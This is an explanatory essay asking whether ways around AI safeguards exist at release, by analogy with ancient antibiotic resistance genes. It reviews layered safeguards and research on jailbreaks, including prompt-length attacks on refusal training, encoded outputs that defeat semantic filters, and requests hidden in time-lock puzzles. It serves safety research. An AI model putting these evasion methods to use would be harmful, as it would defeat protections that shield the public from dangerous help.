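# Whether ways around AI safeguards exist before release, and how far the comparison with antibiotic resistance genes holds

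## Antibiotic resistance genes, AI safeguards and jailbreaks

Antibiotic resistance genes let bacteria survive drugs meant to kill them. Many are far older than the drugs. Bacteria made an enzyme that destroys penicillin before hospitals had the drug, and frozen ground has preserved resistance genes from the last ice age. An AI safeguard is anything a developer puts in place to stop a system giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the system to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Reports of jailbreaks often follow soon after a system's release, much as doctors met resistant infections soon after they began to use antibiotics. Because many resistance genes already existed, resistance was not simply a reaction to the drugs, as the timing might suggest. The timing of jailbreaks might likewise suggest that they are a reaction to safeguards,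 but whether that is also wrong is a separate question. The comparison helps only a reader who knows what the biologists found and how they found it.

### How a resistance gene works

Penicillin works by imitating part of the material that bacteria use to build their walls. The wall is made of long chains, which enzymes called transpeptidases tie together at a short piece that ends in two units of the amino acid alanine. Penicillin's core is a ring of four atoms, the β-lactam ring, whose shape closely resembles that piece. *Beta-lactamase induction and cell wall metabolism in Gram-negative bacteria* explains that the transpeptidase binds the drug instead of the chains and stops tying them together. The bacterium can then no longer hold its wall together.

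A resistance gene encodes something that interrupts this sequence. The most direct interruption is an enzyme that destroys the drug. The β-lactamases do this by cutting open the β-lactam ring, which makes the drug useless. The first one described was penicillinase, which destroys penicillin. Other enzymes attach a chemical group to the drug or alter it by oxidation or reduction. *Bacterial Resistance to Antimicrobial Agents* classes all of these as enzymatic mechanisms and ranks the β-lactamases as the oldest known and most diverse.

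A bacterium can also expel a drug intact. An efflux pump is a protein assembly in the cell's envelope that carries molecules out, and if it removes an antibiotic quickly enough, the concentration inside never becomes lethal. Pumps tend to act on a wider range of molecules than cutting enzymes do, so a single pump may protect against several unrelated drugs.

In *The Silent Pandemic*, a history of early drug resistance, Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini (2026) distinguish intrinsic resistance, which follows from how a kind of bacterium is built, from acquired resistance, which a previously susceptible bacterium gains by mutation or by taking up genes from another cell. These genes usually travel on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria, sometimes between species. A resistance gene can therefore exist in one organism for a very long time before it appears in another that makes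 people ill.

### The penicillin-destroying enzyme of 1940

The earliest of the classic findings came from Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, biochemists in the Oxford group that turned penicillin into a medicine. They mixed an extract of the gut bacterium now called *Escherichia coli* with a solution containing one milligram of penicillin. They kept the mixture at 37°C for three hours, beside an equally strong penicillin solution without the extract, then tested whether each could still stop bacteria growing. The treated penicillin "had entirely lost its growth-inhibiting activity", according to the original report, as quoted by Orsini and colleagues, while the control had kept its full strength. Since both solutions had spent the same time at the same temperature, something in the extract had destroyed the drug, rather than ordinary decay.

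*Extended-spectrum beta-lactamases* dates the finding to 28 December 1940. On 12 February 1941, the Oxford group treated the first patient in its own published series, a policeman with a spreading infection of the face and eyes. He improved, but the supply ran out after five days and he died in March. Abraham, Chain and colleagues (1941) report in *Further Observations on Penicillin* that they recovered some of the drug from his urine and reused it, first for him and later for another patient. A medicine this scarce could not have produced resistance in the world's bacteria. The enzyme was therefore discovered before penicillin was in wide clinical use, but not before its first use, since Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, had treated newborn babies' eye infections with it in 1930, as Henry (2019) notes in *Etymologia*.

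At first, the enzyme was a production problem for the Oxford group. Abraham and colleagues had to grow the mould and harvest the liquid under strictly sterile conditions, because certain contaminating bacteria would destroy the penicillin. Few people saw the enzyme as a medical problem. Doctors wanted penicillin for staphylococci and streptococci, and as *What's in a Name?* points out, an enzyme from a different bacterium did not seem to threaten that use.

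The experiment shows that one enzyme existed in one kind of bacterium by a certain date. It does not show how old the enzyme is or how common such defences were in nature.

### The resistome

Surveys of soil began to fill the second of those gaps. Soil was an obvious place to look because most antibiotics in medical use derive from substances that soil microorganisms make. In 2006 Vanessa D'Costa, Gerard Wright and colleagues tested soil bacteria against 21 antibiotics and found strains that resisted many of them at once. According to Harvard Medical School, Wright coined the term "antibiotic resistome" the same year. The resistome is all the antibiotic resistance genes, and their precursors, in a given environment or in bacteria at large. A precursor is a gene that does not protect against a drug but could do so after a modest change, for instance if the cell made much more of the gene's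 product.

In a later survey, *The Culturable Soil Antibiotic Resistome*, Walsh and Duffy (2013) isolated 412 resistant bacteria from farmland, city soil and pristine soil. All of them resisted more than one drug, and over 80% resisted between 16 and 23 antibiotics. Because the survey selected resistant bacteria, these proportions do not describe soil bacteria in general, but they do show that resistant soil bacteria seldom resist only one drug. Efflux pumps accounted for an important part of the resistance. Walsh and Duffy also tested the soil DNA for several mobile resistance genes that cause problems in hospitals and found none, which is evidence against the idea that the resistance in soil simply came from clinics.

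Harvard Medical School describes researchers who tested whether soil bacteria could eat antibiotics. They gave bacteria from 11 soils each of 18 medically important antibiotics as their only food, and more than 600 strains grew. One soil sample came from a Pennsylvania island that nobody had disturbed for a century. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the soils.

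These findings suggest that the resistance genes are old but don't prove it. The researchers collected their soils more than half a century after antibiotics came into mass use, and both drugs and bacteria spread from place to place. Showing that the genes came first requires material that could not have been contaminated by either since mass use began.

### How to show that a gene is older than a drug

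*Revealing antibiotic resistance’s ancient roots* describes a 2011 study in which D'Costa and colleagues extracted DNA from permafrost sediments about 30,000 years old in Beringia, the region around the Bering Strait that includes Alaska and the Yukon. They searched the DNA for known types of resistance gene and found a varied collection that confers resistance to β-lactams (penicillin's family), tetracyclines and glycopeptides (the family of vancomycin, which hospitals use for serious infections).

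A result like this could be wrong if modern DNA got into the sample, or if a sequence that looks like a resistance gene doesn't provide resistance. The team authenticated the DNA as ancient, and a laboratory in France independently confirmed the results. To check function, the team produced the protein encoded by the ancient version of one vancomycin resistance gene, *vanA*, and worked out its three-dimensional structure. The protein closely resembled the modern one in structure and activity. This is strong evidence that the ancient *vanA* was a working resistance gene, and reasonable evidence that the others were too.

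Biologists have used other kinds of dating too, and they fail in different ways, which is partly why their agreement is convincing:

- **Living bacteria from old ice.** *Culturing Ancient Bacteria Carrying Resistance Genes from Permafrost and Comparative Genomics* describes 28 species grown from Siberian permafrost about 2.7 million years old. For the seven species that its researchers compared with modern relatives, resistance did not differ significantly. But the genomes themselves gave no usable date, so the age of the bacteria rests on the age of the sediment.
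- **Family trees of genes.** Researchers compare the sequences of related genes in many living species and estimate how long ago they diverged. For the β-lactamases the answer exceeds two billion years by some estimates, while *Etymologia* (2016), a short note on the word β-lactamase, gives one to two billion. The figures depend on assumptions about how fast genes change, although no plausible correction would bring them anywhere near the twentieth century.
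- **Reconstructed ancestors.** From such a tree one can infer the probable sequence of an ancestral enzyme, make it in the laboratory and test it. Reconstructed β-lactamases two to three billion years old broke down a range of antibiotics, among them third-generation cephalosporins, which chemists developed only in the later twentieth century.
- **Old collections.** According to *Self-resistance in Streptomyces, with Special Reference to β-Lactam Antibiotics*, a comparison in 1978 found that soil *Streptomyces* strains isolated thirty years earlier made β-lactamase about as often as new ones. Had medical use driven the trait in soil, the new strains should have had much more of it.

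The reconstructed enzymes show that a resistance gene can be older than its use against a drug. An enzyme may be able to break down a drug that no chemist has yet made, but that ability doesn't matter until the drug arrives. The same is true of many members of the resistome. Some protect organisms from the antibiotics they make themselves. According to *The multifaceted roles of antibiotics and antibiotic resistance in nature*, most organisms that make an antibiotic carry the matching resistance gene, usually in the same cluster as the genes for making the drug. Others have functions unrelated to antibiotics. Pumps can expel waste and other toxic substances, and the outer membrane of one large group of bacteria is a general barrier that happens to keep out glycopeptides.

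### What the drugs changed

Penicillin worked at first because resistance genes, though old, were mostly absent from the bacteria that were making people ill. The few collections of disease-causing bacteria that predate antibiotics contain little resistance, as *Functional Characterization of Bacteria Isolated from Ancient Arctic Soil Exposes Diverse Resistance* notes for *Salmonella*, *Klebsiella* and *Escherichia*. Use of the drugs then quickly raised the proportion of resistant bacteria. Penicillin killed the susceptible bacteria, while those that made the enzyme survived. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found very few penicillin-resistant staphylococci before 1944. Orsini and colleagues report that the resistant share rose from 12.5% to 38% between April 1946 and June 1947, and by 1948 it had reached 59%.

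Not all resistance is ancient. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon showed that staphylococci could become resistant in the laboratory if successive generations grew in weak dilutions of penicillin, and researchers have since documented new resistance mutations many times. So a large stock of resistance existed before the drugs, drug use spread parts of that stock into dangerous bacteria, and some further resistance arose afterwards.

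### The safeguards that a request meets

In this comparison, the AI systems are large language models, which run chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn from a vast amount of text, including some about weapons, poisons and computer intrusion, and without safeguards they would help with harmful requests much as they help with any others. Developers therefore add several defences. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes most of them.

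Developers can limit access to a model before anyone types a prompt, starting with who may use it. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners who work on defending computer systems. Access also depends on whether outsiders can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who has the weights can alter them and remove any protections the developer trained in. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that defenders have made much less progress on models whose weights outsiders can obtain than on models that users reach only through a company's servers.

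A request from a permitted user then typically goes through a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks requests that look harmful. Harmful requests can be hard to distinguish from harmless ones. In computer security, for example, a person who asks a model to find weaknesses in a program may want to repair the program or break into it, and may word the request identically in either case. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block these ambiguous requests as well as plainly harmful ones. They also block some requests that are probably innocent, which the company calls a safety margin, so a request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. A wider margin misses fewer harmful requests but produces more false positives, harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, which frustrates more honest users.

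If the classifier lets the request pass, it reaches the model, which the company has trained during development to decline harmful requests. This refusal training produces a tendency spread through the model's weights rather than a list of forbidden topics, and no one can tell in advance exactly which requests the model will refuse. If the model begins to answer a harmful request anyway, a classifier may still check its output and cut the answer off.

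The last safeguard is monitoring, in which the developer analyses past use for patterns of abuse, such as an account that repeatedly returns to different parts of one dangerous project. This can reveal a harmful purpose that isn't clear from any single request, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already received.

Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth" and accepts that no layer is perfect on its own. An input that would make the bare model comply may fail against the complete system because a classifier catches it, so a finding about a model does not automatically apply to the product built around it.

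Protection also varies by subject, so a developer's claim that its safeguards are strong may be true only for some subjects. Davies uses the time his team needs to break a safeguard as a rough measure of its strength. He says the same model held out for about five hours on requests for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. He attributes the difference to where companies have spent effort. In a competition his team ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, models' resistance to jailbreaks rose only modestly with their general ability.

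### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" covers anything from coaxing one rude sentence out of a chatbot to reliably obtaining expert help with a weapon. Most discussions separate these cases by how much the method unlocks.

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic further divides narrow jailbreaks by what they unblock. Some unblock only answers in the safety margin, or in the ambiguous zone beyond it, which were unlikely to do harm anyway. Others release something harmful, but only in one particular form, so an attacker who needs a different kind of help has to start over.

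Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one method that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Davies, who compares such a method to a recipe, adds that it must keep working and producing accurate information from one exchange to the next, because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. A method could in principle be broad without being reusable, or reusable without being broad, but in practice developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they combine both properties.

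Jailbreaks range continuously from narrow to universal. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating their severity, which it is preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores the number of distinct offensive tasks for which a technique works instead of sorting techniques into two categories. Breadth also matters for the comparison with biology. Few specialists would dispute that some narrow way around a safeguard existed on the day of release, but claiming that a universal one existed is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

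### The question that joins the two halves

Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust against jailbreaks, and that it expects people to find some in its own models. Davies says that his team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test. Neither statement addresses when those jailbreaks come into existence. The enzyme that destroys penicillin existed before the drug reached hospital wards. Inputs that defeat an AI system's safeguards may likewise exist when the developer releases it, or they may arise later, as attackers invent new methods and the developer changes the system.

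A resistance gene is present in a living cell whether or not a biologist looks for it, but an input that gets around a safeguard may be text that nobody has ever written, so it is less clear what it means for that input to "exist" before release. The question still affects how to interpret a system's record. If the ways around a safeguard are present at release, a first month without reported jailbreaks means only that nobody has found one or nobody has reported it, and blocking one reported jailbreak gives little indication of how many remain. If they mostly arise later, careful testing before release could give real assurance for a time, and the main task would be to keep up with new methods.

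Two results from Davies's talk show how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. His team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took them more than seven hours. The first attack existed before the test, but Davies does not say whether it existed before the model. In the second case, seven hours of skilled work might have uncovered a weakness present since release, produced a method that had not existed before, or both, and we cannot tell which from the time taken.

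## What it means for a route to exist before release

A route is any input that would defeat a given safeguarded system, even if nobody has found it or ever written it. A combination lock leaves the factory with a combination that opens it, even if nobody ever dials those numbers. Likewise, once a developer has fixed a model's weights and the classifiers around it, each possible input has a definite chance of drawing out a harmful answer, so whether any input would get through is already settled when the system ships.

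Someone who calls jailbreaks "pre-existing", though, may mean any of four things:

1. Some input would defeat the system as the developer shipped it.
2. The capability that the safeguard blocks, and the internal feature that the route uses, were in the model before the developer added the safeguard.
3. People already knew the technique.
4. A known technique works on release day without adaptation.

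One of these can be true while another is false. For example, the Oxford group knew of an enzyme that destroys penicillin years before resistant staphylococci became common at Hammersmith Hospital.

### Testing the four claims

A tester can confirm that a system shipped with a route by using one working input and an unchanged copy of the system. If someone finds a jailbreak in March for a system released in January, and the developer has changed nothing since, the same text would have worked in January. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt may fail nine times and succeed the tenth. The tester therefore has to set a standard, such as the input succeeding at least half the time. Without a standard, the claim that a route existed is trivial, because a model that gives every word at least a tiny probability could in principle produce any text in response to any prompt.

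Refuting the claim that a route exists requires a guarantee that covers every possible input, and failed attacks cannot provide one, however many there are. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe one design that would allow such a guarantee. If a provider accepts only pre-approved inputs and returns only pre-approved outputs, the model works like a large lookup table, and the provider could check every combination. They add that the checking might be unreasonably expensive, and few people would want such a chatbot.

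The claim about capability concerns the model underneath the safeguards. A developer can test it by requesting the same harmful help from the model before refusal training and from the finished model under a successful jailbreak. If the early model could do the task, the capability existed before the safeguard. If it could not, the capability came from something else, such as later training, a tool, or information the attacker put in the prompt.

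Some published evidence supports an early origin. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that one common training method taught a model to avoid toxic text but did not remove what it had learned about such text earlier. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe much of this training as reweighting, which makes harmful outputs less likely but still possible. They also tested several kinds of filter on a range of models, and the rate of harmful output levelled off above zero every time. But they detected harm mainly by keywords, so some of what remained may have been harmless text containing suspicious words.

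The internal feature is harder to date than the capability, because researchers must first identify what inside the model the route depends on.

A single dated record from before the release, such as a paper, a forum post, a code archive or a company's own red-teaming notes, is enough to confirm that people already knew the technique. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that they didn't, since attackers have good reason to keep a working technique to themselves. The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the technique. Almost every jailbreak is old if the description is "disguise the request as something else", but new if the description is the exact wording of the prompt. Anyone who dates a technique should therefore define what would count as the same technique before looking at the record.

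The easiest claim to test is that a known technique works on release day without adaptation. The tester takes prompts archived before the release, runs them unchanged against the complete system on the first day, and counts the successes. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, reports a similar test of two small filters, though not on their release days. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark, 34% got past Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past Google's ShieldGemma. The models behind the filters had been altered to answer harmful questions, so these figures apply only to the filters, not to a complete product.

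The team then disguised the same prompts with simple encodings. Every encoding raised the share that got past Llama Guard, to between 66% and 88%, and most also raised the share that got past ShieldGemma. So a filter may stop a known prompt but let through a lightly altered version. In that case, the technique was known but had to be adapted.

A technique that works unchanged on release day also proves that the shipped system had a route. But a system may have a route even when every known technique fails, since the route may rely on a trick nobody has thought of yet. A well-known trick may fail against a new release because the developer trained the model to resist it.

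### Routes that open after release

Developers keep changing their systems. They may retrain the model, or loosen a classifier because it blocked too many harmless requests. An input that failed in January can then work in March. The same text was not a route in January, because the system was different then.

A new tool can also create a route around the safeguards, even if the developer doesn't change the model. One of Glukhov and colleagues' arguments requires a model that can apply any encoding a user specifies without making mistakes. They acknowledge that the language models of 2023 often failed at such precise work, making errors even in arithmetic. But they point out that a code interpreter, which runs programs for the model, could supply the missing precision. Adding one would then open a route that did not exist before, with the same weights and the same classifier. The tool may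 also do the harm itself. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a connection to an e-mail service, which could combine several individually permissible outputs into behaviour that the provider would have forbidden.

In cases like these, the capability may be old and the technique well known, but the route is new. The closest biological parallel is a bacterium that becomes resistant when it takes up a plasmid. Dating a route therefore requires a record of the whole configuration: the model version, the classifiers, the tools, and who had access. A model's name is not enough, because a company can keep the name through many changes.

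### Why the existence of a route is a weak claim

The claim that some input would defeat the shipped system is easily true because there are so many possible inputs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and accepts prompts of exactly 20 tokens. There are then 50,000^20 possible prompts, or about 10^94. If the safeguards fail on only one prompt in a billion, about 10^85 prompts still defeat them, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). To leave no routes at all, the failure rate would have to be lower than about one in 10^94, and lower still for real systems, which accept far longer prompts.

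Nearly all of these routes would be gibberish, because nearly all strings of 20 random tokens are. A developer could remove almost all of the 10^94 by blocking anything that does not look like language, but this would not obviously remove every route. If a writer has about ten sensible choices for each token, there are 10^20 sensible prompts of that length, and a failure rate of one in a billion would leave a hundred billion routes among them.

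This calculation assumes a failure rate and does not establish one. Nobody can sample more than a minute fraction of the possible prompts, and the true rate for some kinds of harmful request could be zero, for instance if the model has never learned anything about the subject. But the calculation does show how demanding it is for a developer to claim that no route exists, since that claim must hold for every possible prompt.

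It also shows why the existence of routes tells us so little about safety. With a failure rate of one in a billion, an attacker who guessed at random would need about a billion guesses, which is a lot but not unthinkable. With a failure rate of one in 10^50 there would still be about 10^44 routes, and random guessing would never find any of them. Both systems have an enormous number of routes, but only the first is in danger from guesswork. (Real attackers do much better than guess, so what matters is the effort that a skilled search takes, which researchers can measure.)

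Formal proofs can have the same limitation. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that some adversarial prompts will evade any checker of the kind it considers, but notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct them.

### A long enough prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, do not need to assume a failure rate. They start from the way that a prompt changes what a model is likely to write next. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one badly behaved with respect to some particular behaviour, such as making racist statements. If P stands for the probabilities that the model gives to different texts, then

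P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

where P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. Successful training makes α very small.

A prompt shifts these weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model will continue like the bad source after a prompt s are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

The second factor is large when the bad source is much more likely than the good one to write s. Suppose each sentence taken from the bad source adds at least β, on average, to the log odds. The log odds start at roughly −log(1/α), so the odds are even after about log(1/α)/β sentences.

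For example, if a behaviour has a probability of one in a million without prompting, and each sentence an attacker writes adds 1 to its log-odds, about 14 sentences bring it to even odds, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. If better training made the unprompted behaviour a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, the attacker would need about 28 sentences, which is only twice as many.

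The theorem itself goes beyond even odds. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt. They prove that some prompt will bring the model's average score for its next sentence below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and that this prompt needs no more than

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

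sentences. With the figures above and an ε of 0.1, that is about 18 sentences.

They go on to consider several defences, all of which make the prompt longer without making it impossible:

- If the developer generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the bound grows by log n divided by β. Choosing from a thousand answers adds about seven sentences when β is 1.
- If the developer puts a standing instruction to behave well in front of every conversation, the extra length is roughly proportional to the length of the instruction.
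- In a conversation, the model's own polite refusals become part of the text that it is continuing, and this favours the good source. The attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

To test whether real models behave like this, Wolf and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. There is no known way to separate a real model into its good and bad sources, so they trained a second copy to display the bad behaviour and used it as a stand-in. The chat model began to behave badly after reading about three sentences of the stand-in's text, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. A standing instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. But they tested a personality trait ("agreeableness") and the expression of anti-immigration views, so the result does not show that a model would provide detailed help with a weapon as readily.

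The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero, which may not hold for a real system. If training removed a behaviour completely, or the model never learned it, the theorem would not apply to that behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the two sources stay distinct however long the prompt becomes. If each new sentence shifted the odds less than the one before, the attacker might need a much longer prompt than the formula gives. And the guarantee covers only the next sentence, whereas a harmful project needs long and accurate answers. Wolf and colleagues reply that one could repeat the argument with paragraphs in place of sentences, although α and β would then have different values.

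A more practical objection is that an attacker cannot sample text from a model's bad source. In the paper's experiment, however, an imperfect substitute for that source was good enough.

The theorem does not account for classifiers. A prompt works in this argument because a well-behaved source would almost never write it, which may also make it conspicuous. A classifier that screens requests might well block 14 sentences of openly racist text before they reached the model. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect routes through a model protected only by its refusal training, and much less reason to expect them through a complete product. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

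One of their measurements complicates the claim that the feature behind a route is older than the safeguard. They estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before that training. Training may thus have made the bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If so, the capability would be older than the safeguard, but the safeguard itself would have created part of the weakness. They leave this as a conjecture, and two behaviours in one family of models are limited evidence.

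### Judging text by its meaning

Developers can also check what the model writes. Glukhov and colleagues study filters that allow or block text based on its meaning, which they call semantic censorship. They give two arguments that no such filter can be perfect.

The first uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and models produce texts of limited length. They rely instead on experience from computer security, where people who detect malicious software have found it very hard to judge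 what a program will do, especially when its author is trying to deceive them.

The second argument from Glukhov and colleagues does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to write its answer in a code that the user can decode. A forbidden text is as harmful in code as in plain language, so the filter ought to block the coded version too. But for any innocent-looking text, there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the output, with no information about the user's code, cannot rule this out, so it would have to block every text to block all those that might be harmful. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the filter must permit either every output or none.

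This proof sets a very strict standard. A recipe for soup could be a coded plan for a weapon, but only if the user has asked the model to use that code, and a filter that also checked the request might detect it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result does not apply to methods that examine inputs and outputs together. They also say they did not consider methods that read a model's internal states, though they expect both approaches to have difficulties of their own. A developer could also block any output that looks encoded, with some false positives. This would not meet the proof's standard, because a code can make a forbidden text look innocent, but it would make the attacker's work harder. They also acknowledge that the argument fails if the model cannot follow the code accurately.

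A user may be able to assemble a forbidden result from several answers that are each harmless on their own, but only if the user already knows how the pieces fit together. It is unclear whether such a user has found a route around the safeguard, because the safeguard allowed only what it was supposed to allow. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) separates "security adversaries" from "inferential adversaries" and sets different criteria for defending against each. A system could pass a test that covers single answers and fail one that covers everything a user has learned, so people who disagree about whether a route existed may be using different tests.

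Glukhov and colleagues argue that computer security has always had problems with no perfect solution, and they recommend the field's usual remedies, such as controlling access and monitoring what users do.

### Filters that compute less than the model

A classifier has to run on every request, so developers usually make it much smaller and faster than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues prove that this difference can leave a gap in the protection. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and two other cryptographers introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In the original version, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get a number n, picks another number r, and asks for the result of squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Someone who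 knows the two primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

The construction hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in a prompt. A program that generates text uses random numbers to choose each word. Ball and colleagues replace these numbers with the puzzle, processed to look random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other from the same generator. A model that knows how the generator works can recover the numbers, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs too briefly to do all the squarings cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. More exactly, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an adversarial source and a model for which this happens, provided that time-lock puzzles exist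 and the filter runs for significantly less time than the model.

Cryptographers have not proved that the squarings must take so long, but few would expect a developer to find a shortcut. A quantum computer would break the original puzzle, though researchers have proposed replacements that might survive one. The condition on speed is more open to challenge. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, which they describe as the newest and largest filter in its family, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A developer could use a more powerful filter, and the theorem does not cover one as powerful as the model. But Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful would still need the untrusted model.

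Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about filters that check outputs, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It assumes instead that the harm in an answer shows only later, when someone acts on it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure that determines what is harmful. Ball and colleagues' own example is a complicated business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the result has little bearing on an answer that any chemist would recognise as instructions for a poison.

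Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues extend their argument to these filters, as long as the hidden message can survive the edits. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without cryptography. It considers a defence that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and always gives similar rewrites to similar prompts. A prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The defence leaves all of those unchanged, so it has to leave the border prompt unchanged too. If the danger also rises steeply enough beyond the border, a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through.

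Real safeguards often break both assumptions. A classifier that blocks requests can treat two very similar prompts completely differently. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 have a safety margin, so some safe prompts do not pass unchanged. The theorem does not apply to a system that accepts false positives, but such a system may still have routes.

Ball and colleagues' theorem is narrower than the version that reached the general public. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that jailbreaks will always exist if developers devote less computation to safety than to capability. *Lecture 18* (2026), Zach Marinov and Luke Fitzgerald's notes on a lecture that Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, gave at MIT in April 2026, explains that for every honest model there is a malicious replacement built to look for hidden puzzles and obey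 them. The theorem does not show that an honestly trained model already on the market has a jailbreak. The attacker and the malicious model need no shared password, but the model still has to contain the machinery that unlocks the message.

Ball and colleagues give two answers to the objection that their model is contrived. The first is that an outside body, such as a regulator, often cannot inspect a company's model, so any filter it imposed would have to work for every model, including a malicious one. This is a good argument against trusting a filter designed without seeing the model's weights, but it has less force for a developer who trained the model and can examine it.

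Their other answer comes from the history of computer security, where weaknesses that looked artificial have later caused real losses. They mention a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when a thief used it to take more than $60 million. They also cite later work, inspired by their own, in which researchers got harmful answers from several commercial chatbots by making requests that took a lot of computation to decode. Those attacks show that the chatbots had routes around their safeguards when the researchers tested them. But the evidence for this is the inputs that worked, and it would be just as strong if nobody had proved the theorem.

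## Whether jailbreaks exploit features the model needs

Proofs that ways around safeguards exist do not identify what makes them work inside a real model. Some antibiotic resistance genes have other functions in the cell, such as pumping out waste, which a bacterium would lose along with the gene. Jailbreaks might likewise depend on something the model uses for its ordinary work. If so, that feature would have existed before the safeguard was added, and a developer could not remove it without making the model worse.

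Researchers first developed this idea for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "ship". Safeguard classifiers sort text in much the same way, but most of the direct evidence still comes from images, and only part of it applies to language models.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err. For example, changing the pixels in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small to see can make a network classify it as a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these alterations change patterns that really do help a network recognise cats. Many researchers had treated such errors as flaws that better training would remove.

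Their definitions start with a two-class task, where y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over all images. In other words, its sign tends to match the class.
- A feature is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum covers every alteration δ that is small enough to count. It still tends to match the class after the worst of these alterations.
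- A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose ear shape has an average score of 0.9, and no small alteration can lower that score by more than 0.1. Its worst average is 0.8, so it is robust. A faint texture in the fur has an average score of 0.6, but a small alteration can lower it by 1. Its worst average is −0.4, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on unaltered photographs, where both features help, so the network learns to use both.

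### Two experiments with altered photographs

Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They started with a network that relied more on robust features because it had gone through adversarial training, which is training on images altered to fool the network. For each training photograph, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's internal representations of the two were nearly the same. They then gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. This image contained the features that the robust network used, but everything else in it came from a photograph chosen without regard to the label.

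They trained a new network on this "robustified" dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified photographs. As a control, they used the same procedure to build a second dataset from a network that had not been adversarially trained.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% |
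| Ordinary, on the robustified dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% |

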